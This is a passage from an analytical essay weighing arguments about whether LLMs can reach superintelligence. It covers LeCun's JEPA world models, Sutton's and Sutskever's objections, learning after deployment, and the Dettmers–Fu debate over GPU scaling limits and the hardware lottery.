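An obvious response is to train the same kind of model on video. Developers already train many LLMs on images as well as text. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, objects that much of the data from cameras and other sensors is unpredictable, and that generative methods, which try to predict the data itself, don't work well on it. A model can assign a probability to every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. A network that has to predict every pixel in a video of a windy street will use much of its capacity on the leaves, whose movements it can't predict.

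LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, then estimates the next representation from the current one and the action taken. Training minimizes

‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × (penalty for collapse)

where zₜ is the representation at time t, aₜ is the action, F is the predictor and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every observation the same representation, and every prediction would be perfect and useless. Since the encoder and predictor learn together, the encoder tends to drop details that the predictor can't forecast, such as the leaves. The result is a world model, a network that forecasts the consequences of actions. To plan, a program tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks one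 that ends close to the representation of the goal.

LeCun began this work at Meta. *LeCuration* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and could then plan movements for a robot arm without training on the specific task. Dina reports that LeCun raised about $1 billion for AMI, and in March 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported him saying that the company planned to release its first models "quickly". AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes another researcher who turned toward the physical world, Louis Castricato, who had spent almost eight years on LLMs when he began to feel that he was hitting a dead end.

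The published results are promising but small. In *H-JEPA* (2026), a paper from AMI and several universities, Zhang, Terver and colleagues stacked JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its predictions become goals for the level beneath. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level version needed less computation to plan. The higher levels retained the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63%. The researchers tested plans based on real robot data only against recordings.

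The same paper provides an unexpected reply to LeCun's first objection by explaining that a world model with a single timescale has to predict a distant future in many small steps, so its errors compound. The problem therefore affects step-by-step prediction in general, including prediction with JEPAs, and AMI's remedy is to take fewer, larger steps. An LLM that writes an outline before filling in the details does something similar.

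Other work on world models also shows both progress and fragility. LeWorldModel, which serves as H-JEPA's lowest level, makes much larger prediction errors on physically impossible events, such as an object teleporting, which suggests it has learned some physical regularities. But according to French Tech Journal, systems with pretrained encoders still do better in visually complex 3D scenes. *La-JEPA* (2026), a robot-control model, succeeded in 95.2% of trials in clean simulated scenes and 56.5% in randomized ones. A researcher writing for Robohub says that long-range planning with modern world models "remains fragile". None of these experiments shows that a world model can do what LLMs can't at a scale large enough for a meaningful comparison.

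### Robots and teenage drivers

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without any training for it, or a level 5 self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person could, yet any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. His remarks appear in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He accepts that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, but says this is because those subjects consist of predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

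A month later, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ran something close to the first part of this test. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), it gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models built on language learn almost nothing useful about physical action. But the model still failed 39% of the time, and the simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real machines.

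*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The trial doesn't meet LeCun's standard of a robot that works untrained, because DeepMind built the models for robots and the job was narrow. If 96% is the success rate for each part and failures are independent, the robot would handle 17 parts in a row without a mistake only about half the time, and a factory would want a much longer run.

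Driving fits LeCun's description better. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but they stay within mapped areas, and remote staff can help a car that gets stuck. The comparison with a teenager is still somewhat unfair, because the teenager has spent 16 years seeing and moving before the first lesson. An LLM that picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt also looks like a fast learner if we ignore its pretraining. LeCun would agree about the 16 years, since he argues that they build a world model that makes driving easy. The disagreement is then about which kind of pretraining builds that model, and the humanoid trial is some evidence that an LLM's training builds at least part of it.

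Even if LeCun is right, his argument mainly casts doubt on the direct route. A system with no physical understanding would fall short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because too many domains require that understanding. But AI researchers work mainly with code, mathematics and the results of computer experiments, areas where LeCun says LLMs excel.

### Learning from the results of one's own actions

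Sutton set out his objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks a mind learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. An LLM in pretraining doesn't learn this way. It learns to predict what a person would say next, not what will happen next, and it doesn't change when the world responds to its words in a surprising way. Sutton also argues that without a goal there is no right action, so the model has no standard for correcting itself.

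Sutton's view carries particular weight because he wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that advocates of scaling often cite. It argues that in the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Advocates see LLMs as a triumph of that principle, but Sutton thinks LLMs depend heavily on human knowledge, in the form of human text, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

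Reinforcement learning addresses a good part of this objection. When an LLM attempts a proof and a checker rejects it, the model has acted and received a response from its environment, and training uses that response to change the model's parameters. The goal is explicit, and the checker determines whether the proof is correct. Sutton's description therefore fits GPT-3 much better than it fits the reasoning models of 2026.

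But this kind of experience provides little information. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. An RL attempt that a checker marks only as right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, even if it runs to 10,000 tokens. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.01 bits per attempt. Long tasks make this worse, because each attempt takes longer and the final mark doesn't identify which step caused the failure. People learn far more from a failure, since they can usually work out what went wrong. Developers can do something similar by having a model criticize its attempts, but then the training depends on the quality of the criticism.

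AI research suits the existing method unusually well because a training experiment produces a number, such as the loss, within hours or days, and nobody has to judge whether the result sounds right. An LLM could therefore learn from the consequences of its actions in AI research even if it couldn't in diplomacy, so Sutton's objection applies mainly to the direct route.

### Generalizing from little

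Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests but had less economic effect than one would expect from their scores. In one of his examples, a model told to fix a bug introduces a second bug, then brings back the first when told to fix the second.

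Sutskever compared the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever argued that reinforcement learning makes models resemble the first student, because developers build training problems that look like the tests, and the skill doesn't transfer far beyond them.

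Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning than language models do, and not just better starting knowledge. People learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution can't have prepared them for either. Defenders of the models often say that evolution gave people a head start, and he accepts this for seeing and walking, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive within 5 to 20 years and to become superhuman soon after. His company has less computing power than its largest rivals, so it stands to gain if new ideas matter more than scale.

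A 13-year-old has heard or read something like 100 million words, while a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has processed about 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. The model has also learned far more facts and languages than any teenager, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, but that extra knowledge hardly accounts for the whole gap.

Whether poor sample efficiency matters depends on the field. Where text is plentiful or a checker can mark unlimited attempts, it makes training more expensive, but the model can still learn to perform well, and developers can train it once and then run as many copies as they like. Poor sample efficiency is a bigger problem in fields with few examples and no quick way to test an answer, such as a new kind of war or a disease with a dozen known patients. A superintelligence would have to outperform people in those fields too.

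Sutskever's objection is the most serious threat to the indirect route. Experiments on small changes to a known method give plenty of feedback, but inventing a different way to learn requires judging ideas unlike anything in the training data. If models generalize badly, they might greatly speed up ordinary AI research and still fail to find the method that replaces them. However, a model with modest judgment could test a very large number of ideas, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest that models can go beyond close variations on their training problems.

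### Learning after deployment

Once a company releases an LLM, its parameters normally stay fixed. In a June 2025 essay, Patel, the interviewer in both conversations, gave this as his main reason for doubting that AGI was near. He argued that a new employee is often not much use for months but becomes valuable by learning the job, while an LLM never gets better than it was on its first day. He compared correcting an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has also never played.

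Updating a model's parameters while it is in use is possible but risky, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. In most systems, the harness instead saves useful notes to files and puts them back into the model's input when they seem relevant. This works well for facts, such as where a company keeps its test data, and less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Long inputs also cause problems. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models used the beginning and end of a long input well but neglected the middle.

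A company can also train a new version of an LLM on what its users' agents got right and wrong, which improves every copy at once, whereas each new employee has to start over. If new versions come every few months, the copies learn continually as a group even though no single copy does. This is a reasonable substitute for individual learning where many users need the same skill, but it does little for knowledge that exists in only one laboratory or that a company won't share.

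A language model's fixed parameters are more likely to slow its AI research than to prevent it. Research projects already depend on written records, code and tables of results, which a new copy of the model can read. A copy that can't absorb a year's experience of failed experiments may repeat some of them, but experiments on small models take little compute.

### What researchers thought in 2025

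In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Skeptics of LLMs often cite this figure, which shows that LeCun's doubts were common among academic researchers at the time.

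The survey is weaker evidence about the position in December 2026. The respondents answered before most of the progress in reasoning models. Academics may also have been less familiar than company researchers with unreleased systems, though they had less money at stake. The question was about "current AI approaches", so someone who now expects success from large-scale RL, looped transformers and teams of agents might be disagreeing with the majority of 2025 or might be describing something that majority had never considered. The question also didn't cover the indirect route. A respondent could consistently say that scaling won't produce AGI and expect scaled-up LLMs to help invent the method that does.

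## The case that GPUs are close to their physical limit, and the reply

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, doubts that hardware can keep improving, whereas LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever doubt the way LLMs learn. Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on running large models with less memory. He isn't hostile to the technology, and a month after the essay he published a guide urging people to use AI agents. He argues that people who forecast superintelligence treat computation as abstract and forget that it takes space, energy and money. In December 2025 he thought that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. His argument also counts against the indirect route, because he thinks even a superintelligent researcher would find little left to improve in chips or neural networks.

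### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

According to Dettmers, a computer processes information by moving data to where it is needed and then combining it into something new. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient but help much less with the moving, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a store of recently used data on the processor. The second and third levels use the same technology as the first, but they are slower because they are larger and so lie farther from the arithmetic units. Dettmers says a designer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but memory couldn't supply data fast enough for it.

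A worked example shows the size of the problem. Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and reads 4 × 10¹² bytes per second from its HBM, which is roughly an Nvidia H100. To stay busy, it has to perform

10¹⁵ / (4 × 10¹²) = 250 operations per byte

When an LLM generates one token for one user, it uses each weight (or parameter) in one multiplication and one addition. At one byte per weight, that is 2 operations per byte read from memory, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving 125 users with each reading of the weights would raise this to 250 operations per byte.

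Real machines behave this way. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports test results for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from Nvidia's current generation. With 5 requests at a time, the rack produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second but only 32 per user, and the slowest tenth of users waited more than 9 seconds for their first token, compared with 0.2 seconds in the 5-request test.

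Sharing the work among users has a limit, because each conversation needs its own store of intermediate results, called the key-value cache. NVIDIA (2026) notes that agents carry a growing history from one turn to the next. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds that long conversations strain HBM capacity, so operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory. Pretraining is affected much less, because each time the chip reads a weight, it can use that weight on thousands of tokens. RL is in between, since the model has to write its attempts one token at a time before it can learn from them.

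The energy figures support Dettmers too. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) and that reading one bit from external memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a one-byte weight therefore takes 40,000 femtojoules, while the two operations that use it take 300. If each fetched byte is used in 250 operations, the arithmetic takes 37,500 femtojoules, about the same as the fetching. Even if the arithmetic then took no energy, the total would fall by only about half.

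But forecasts based on memory have been wrong before. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* (2023) noted that memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. In her most pessimistic scenario, memory would limit growth in training computation to threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A version number is a poor measure of scale, but the memory wall clearly didn't stop models from improving. Constantin herself had named some ways around it, including HBM and FlashAttention, an algorithm that computes attention with fewer memory reads and writes.

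### Gains that designers can make only once

Dettmers says GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that designers have since relied on features they could add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones, tensor cores (units that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step), high-bandwidth memory, dedicated hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers.

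Dettmers's best example is number formats. Going from 32 bits to 4 cut the data for each number to an eighth, but 4 bits can be halved only twice more. He has published research on which low-precision formats work best, and he says chip makers have already adopted the results. Any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He expects some gains from faster HBM and better chip packaging. He also expects some from the design of whole racks, such as moving key-value caches between chips more efficiently, but he thought these would run out in 2026 or 2027.

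### Why each improvement costs more than the last

Dettmers's next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. He thinks this is true of every mature field and gives the example of particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have left dark matter unexplained. For LLMs there is a formula. The reducible loss is the part of the loss that a better model could remove, as opposed to the part that comes from text being unpredictable. It falls roughly as a power of the training computation C:

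reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Constantin takes an exponent of about 0.05 from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law. With that exponent, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss requires about a million times the computation (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

This is a large increase in computation, but its size depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss would take only about a thousand times as much computation. A much smaller reduction may also be enough. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities after the loss falls from about 0.76 to about 0.69. With an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, that would take about 7 times as much computation. If half of the 0.76 were irreducible, it would take nearly 60 times as much. Both increases are large but ordinary by the standards of the past decade.

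Dettmers accepts the scaling laws, but he thinks developers can no longer rely on cheaper GPUs to keep scaling. While GPUs were getting exponentially cheaper, developers could buy exponentially more computation without spending exponentially more. Once prices stop falling, the whole increase has to come from larger budgets, and he expects budgets to hit a physical limit quickly.

A better algorithm could still allow further progress, so Dettmers also needs the premise that the transformer is already "close to physically optimal". He argues that its feed-forward layers process local information, and its attention layers gather distant information, in about the simplest way possible. Rival designs address the same problem, so he thinks they can't improve on it much. He concludes that a superintelligence could fill gaps in existing abilities but not extend the frontier. It couldn't speed up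 the manufacturing and testing of new memory, and its attempts to improve itself would meet the same diminishing returns as everyone else's.

### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who worked on FlashAttention, answered within about a week with an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego and runs the kernels team at Together AI, a company that rents out GPUs. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a network's operations on a chip. Fu's main point is that much of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimates that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that the figure is often below 10% when the trained models serve users.

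The 20% figure is approximate. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia built a measure of utilization from counters on the chip. In controlled tests, it came within 2 percentage points of the figure that engineers calculate from the model's size and speed. Across 608 real training jobs, the two agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.78. But nobody in this dispute thinks typical runs are close to 100% utilization.

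Better software can recover some of the waste quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes engineers who raised the speed of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X chips 110-fold in 26 days, without changing the hardware. But the first working version was very poor, producing only 20 tokens per second per chip, and a model that already runs well offers no such gain.

Fu adds that models lag behind hardware. The best models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and no one had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could produce. He also expects gains from training in 4-bit numbers and from co-design, which means designing the model, its kernels and the chip to suit one another. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that separate doublings can multiply to a hundredfold gain. That takes between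 six and seven independent doublings, and Dettmers would question whether that many are left.

The table below multiplies together the parts of Fu's headroom that can be estimated, for a developer who starts from H100s, 8-bit arithmetic and 20% utilization. It leaves out larger clusters because the developer's budget is fixed.

| Source of gain | Plausible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 2 times (to 40%) | 5 times (to 100%) |
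| 4-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit | 2 times | 2 times |
| GB300 chips instead of H100s, per dollar, at equal precision | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| All together | about 9 times | about 23 times |

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the computation used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold per year. If efficiency had to supply all of that growth, a ninefold gain would last 1.6 years, and a gain at the unreachable upper limit would last 2.3 years. Counting from December 2025, the gains would be used up between mid-2027 and early 2028. Fu's numbers therefore lead to almost the same date as Dettmers's estimate of "one, maybe two more years", although the titles of their essays suggest that they disagree.

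But efficiency doesn't have to supply all of the growth, because budgets have been growing too. If it only has to match the 49% per year that Epoch AI measures for chips, a ninefold gain lasts between five and six years. Developers have already used part of that gain. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

When the two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI's impact comes from useful products and wide adoption. Fu said agents were now good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he regards as some of the hardest programming there is. This matters for the indirect route because recovering idle capacity has a clear score, so an LLM can try many versions of a kernel and keep the fastest.

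### Have chips stopped improving?

Price data can test Dettmers's claim about 2018. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit arithmetic, so it excludes gains from using narrower numbers. Steven Ponce's chart of the data shows the best GPU rising from roughly 500 million operations per second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, with the steepest rise after 2017. This contradicts Dettmers on peak arithmetic. But the 2022 record holder, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, is a gaming card, a type of GPU that nobody uses to train frontier models.

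Epoch AI has better data on the chips that AI companies buy. It multiplies each chip's speed by the width of its numbers in bits, so doubling speed by halving precision doesn't count as an improvement. By this measure, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful, or 37 times as powerful per dollar. This measure only partly corrects for precision, because the circuitry for a simple multiplication grows with the square of the number's width, so these figures still include some of the one-off gain from narrower numbers.

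The uneven pace of improvement helps explain why someone could think in 2025 that progress was over. In early 2023, the H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, the generation before it. Average performance per dollar across all purchases then rose 6% per year until mid-2024. After that, it roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. Because progress comes in jumps, a year or two with little improvement is weak evidence of a limit.

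Price also depends on things other than physics. In Epoch AI's table, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Much of that difference comes from how costs are counted, since Google pays what its own chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. This part of the limit comes from vendor lock-in, and if competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would rise even if chips never got faster.

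Dettmers's case holds up best on memory, which, as he says, is still improving more slowly than arithmetic. AI Chip Wars (2026), an unsigned collection of specifications, lists the new Rubin GPU as 5.6 times faster at arithmetic than the Blackwell generation's B200, but only 2.75 times faster at reading memory. Those figures imply that a Rubin GPU must do about 2,300 four-bit operations per byte read from memory to stay busy, twice as many as the B200.

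Even so, memory bandwidth is still improving, with a 2.75-fold increase in one generation. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li reported in November 2026 that, by this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Forkast, a trade news site, reports tests in which a rack of 72 GB300s served roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200.

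Dettmers could reply that these are the rack-level gains he predicted, and that they are about to end. A designer can make the step to 72 GPUs sharing one large job only once, but can then wire together more. *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Kampman, 2026) describes a further round of improvements, from the GPU to the rack. A theory that progress comes from one-off features fits any amount of past progress, so it can be tested only when it gives a date. The first of Dettmers's two years has passed without the halt he expected, and pretraining loss even began to fall faster in 2026.

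### How far digital chips could go

A real limit does exist. Ho and colleagues estimated it by adding up the energy that a digital chip must turn into heat. Flipping a transistor reliably takes at least 10 to 100 times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An operation has to flip between 30 and 3,000 transistors. It also has to charge the wires between them, and the energy for that is

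E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires and V the voltage. Ho and colleagues drew values for each quantity at random from a plausible range, many times over. Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, but the uncertainty is wide. One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40 times to about 1,000.

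At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a 200-fold efficiency gain over the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, would take about 16 years, until around 2038. The one-standard-deviation range is about 2033 to 2043. Dettmers is right that exponential improvement in digital chips has to end, but on these figures he expects that end too early by several years, and probably by more than a decade.

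His point about memory does weaken the estimate. Ho and colleagues mostly counted the energy used by the short wires inside the arithmetic units and left out the energy used to move data to and from external memory, which is much farther away. If arithmetic became 200 times as efficient while memory stayed the same, a chip would have to do 200 times as many operations with each byte it fetches to get the full benefit. Pretraining might allow some of that increase, but a single user's conversation wouldn't. The estimate also leaves out analog chips, as well as reversible chips, which recover part of the energy that would otherwise be lost as heat.

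Energy has also been a small part of the cost so far. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years used about $3,000 of electricity at 2023 prices. Chips could therefore become several times cheaper before electricity became the main expense, even if their energy efficiency didn't improve.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. A training run of 35 days on 20,000 chips at 700 watts each uses nearly 12 million kilowatt-hours, more than 3,000 times as much. This comparison leaves out the energy that evolution spent on designing the brain, and it ignores that a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Still, the brain shows that physics allows general intelligence on very little power. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common but very uncertain guess, it is about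 35 times as efficient as an H100. That gap is well within the central estimate for digital chips.

Dettmers draws the opposite lesson from biology. He argues that human brains have reached their own physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains. Even if he is right, that limit comes from digestion and wouldn't apply to a data center. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains, so it could be far less efficient than a brain and still have energy to spare. A better argument for his view is that the brain keeps its memory where it computes, packed in three dimensions, and silicon built the same way would overheat.

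### What depends on the chips and what depends on the algorithm

For scaling to end within two years, as Dettmers forecast, chips would have to stop improving, but that alone would not be enough. If training computation grows fourfold per year while chips improve by 49%, larger budgets and longer runs supply the remaining factor of about 2.7. If chips had stopped improving in 2025 and everything else had continued, training computation would still have grown about 2.7-fold per year. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how long companies can obtain and afford more chips and the power to run them.

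Dettmers's conclusion about superintelligence depends on a different premise, that no algorithm can produce intelligence with much less computation. If someone found a way to learn as much with a thousandth of the computation, 2025 chips could do what would otherwise require chips a thousand times faster. Falling prices suggest that people do find more efficient methods. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Chips improving at 49% per year would have cut the price only about twofold. The rest came from smaller and better-trained models, better software and perhaps thinner profit margins. Dettmers can fairly answer that it is easier to reproduce an existing ability with less computation than to create a new one.

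Dettmers himself relies on more efficient methods elsewhere in the essay. He warns that the leading companies' data centers could lose their value because small developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach nearly the same performance with far fewer resources. If research can make that much computation unnecessary, it is hard to see why a superintelligent researcher couldn't do the same on a larger scale. Dettmers could reply that those developers kept the transformer and improved their training and data, but that would mean large gains are possible even if the transformer is already optimal.

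The essay also argues against a kind of superintelligence that improves itself without bound. Diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt that kind, but a system could meet Bostrom's definition and then level off. Nothing in the physics of chips suggests that it would have to level off near human ability.

Dettmers's remaining claim is that the transformer is nearly optimal, and he supports it with an argument but no calculation. The claim concerns how efficiently a network moves and combines data on present-day chips, not how many examples it needs to learn, and people need far fewer. The transformer may well be close to the best way to use a GPU, but researchers who kept whatever ran well on GPUs would have arrived at such a design even if a better one existed for other hardware.

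## The case that today's models were chosen to fit GPUs

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. On this view, dependence on GPUs is an accident of history. The video game market funded the development of highly parallel chips, neural networks happened to need the same kind of arithmetic, and researchers then kept the networks that ran fastest on those chips.

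Hooker's oldest example is Charles Babbage's programmable mechanical computer, designed in the 1830s. Nobody could make its parts accurately enough, and engineers had to rediscover its principles a century later. Neural networks were held back for about three decades. Researchers had most of the pieces by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, but computers then mostly executed one instruction after another. AI researchers also worked largely in LISP, a programming language better suited to manipulating symbols than to large numerical calculations. GPUs provided suitable hardware around 2012. The SIGARCH post by Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg contrasts Google's DistBelief, which used tens of thousands of conventional processor cores that year, with the image-recognition network AlexNet, which used two GPUs the same year.

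Hooker's present-day example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design from 2017 in which small groups of units combine their predictions about how the parts of an object fit together. Accelerators handle this step poorly, so large experiments are slow. This is a weaker case than the earlier ones, because nobody knows whether capsule networks would work well on suitable chips. People can usually identify the losers of a hardware lottery only after the hardware has changed, so the theory is much easier to support with past examples than with current ones.

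### How lock-in sustains itself

Chip designers look at what their customers run, which is mostly transformers, and give more of the chip to matrix multiplication. Other methods then run slowly by comparison, so they produce worse results for the same budget, and few companies will pay to try them at scale. Without a large trial, these methods attract no customers, so designers build the next chip to suit transformers again.

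A method that uses GPUs poorly can lose to the transformer even if it needs less arithmetic. If a new method needs only a third of the arithmetic to learn as much as a transformer, but runs at 4% of a chip's peak speed where the transformer runs at 40%, it will take more than three times as long to train on the same chips. A company comparing the two by cost will choose the transformer.

Pruning is an example of this effect. Researchers can often set most of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining weights are scattered irregularly. Hooker lists this as a successful technique that current hardware can't exploit. An H100's matrix units do 16-bit arithmetic about seven times as fast as its general-purpose units, but they work on full blocks of numbers, zeros included. If a developer removes 80% of the weights and moves the work to the general-purpose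 units, the remaining arithmetic takes 40% longer than the full amount did on the matrix units, even without counting the time spent finding the scattered weights. Nvidia's chips since 2020 support one regular pattern, with two zeros in every four weights, so researchers who want the speed have to prune in that pattern.

Other ideas survive by changing shape. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg call this "MatMul-reduction": researchers rewrite a problem as a chain of matrix multiplications, which gives them the benefit of decades of work on software and chips. State-space models are a good example. Like older recurrent networks, they carry a memory of fixed size from token to token. In simplified form, the memory is a grid of numbers S, with

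Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ and yₜ = Sₜqₜ

At each token t, the layer fades the old memory by a factor aₜ, stores a value vₜ under a key kₜ, and uses a query qₜ to read out the result yₜ. Computed in this order, the work is a long chain of small steps that leaves the matrix units idle. But the steps only scale and add, so they can be expanded into

yₜ = Σ (aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ)(kₛ · qₜ)vₛ, summed over all s ≤ t

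The chip can compute all the products kₛ · qₜ within a chunk of text as a single matrix multiplication, so it can process the whole chunk at once and pass one memory on to the next.

The first version of Mamba, a state-space model by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, let each number in the memory fade at its own rate, which ruled out this shortcut. In Mamba-2 (2024), Dao and Gu made whole blocks of the memory fade together, and the new layer ran two to eight times faster. They gave up some flexibility to suit the chip, but the extra speed let them use a much larger memory, so the model wasn't clearly worse. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) adapts a related kind of layer to Google's TPUs.

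Few rivals to the transformer have been tested at large scale. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, which drop attention entirely, have stayed below 15 billion parameters. The largest open models have more than a hundred times as many. Lock-in would explain this gap, but so would companies running small trials and seeing nothing worth scaling up.

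*The novelty exposed* (2026) counts the language-model architectures added to a widely used software library run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Of the 43 added in 2026 up to mid-November, 38 took at least two of their three core blocks of code from another model. This share has risen recently partly because programmers now write the code differently, so the count exaggerates how alike the designs have become.

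### Models shaped for one generation of chips

Developers also fit the details of a transformer to particular chips. Many large models divide each feed-forward layer into blocks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. An expert's width determines the size of the matrices the chip multiplies. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dylan Patel says DeepSeek shaped the experts in its V3 model for Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and those in V4 for Blackwell and Huawei's chips. He says TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, even though Google trains Gemini on TPUs and fits each generation of the model to a generation of the chip.

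Patel concludes that Nvidia's advantage with open models no longer depends much on CUDA, since AI can now write the code for other chips. Companies that build on DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models choose GPUs because the models' dimensions suit GPUs. This vendor lock-in is fairly shallow, because a developer can choose different dimensions for its next model without needing a new idea, whereas a method that doesn't use matrix multiplication at all would need a different chip.

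### Chips for a more serial kind of learning

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern asks what would happen to large GPU data centers if the best training method changed. A shift toward search, in which models explore many possible answers, would do little harm because the chips can explore separate branches independently. A shift toward serial training, in which each step has to wait for the previous one, would be much worse. Gwern suggests this could happen if someone found a training algorithm that needs far fewer examples but can't be spread across many machines, or a recurrent network that has no parallel training mode. It could also happen if training came to depend on choosing the single best example for the model's next step instead of averaging over thousands of examples at once.

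In that case training might benefit from only a few dozen or a few hundred GPUs. Adding more would slow it down, because the GPUs would spend more time passing data to each other. The developer would want one chip that completes each training step as fast as possible, and Gwern suggests one from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate. If such a chip finished each step 50 times as fast as a GPU, a training run that took the developer six months would take a competitor 25 years on GPUs.

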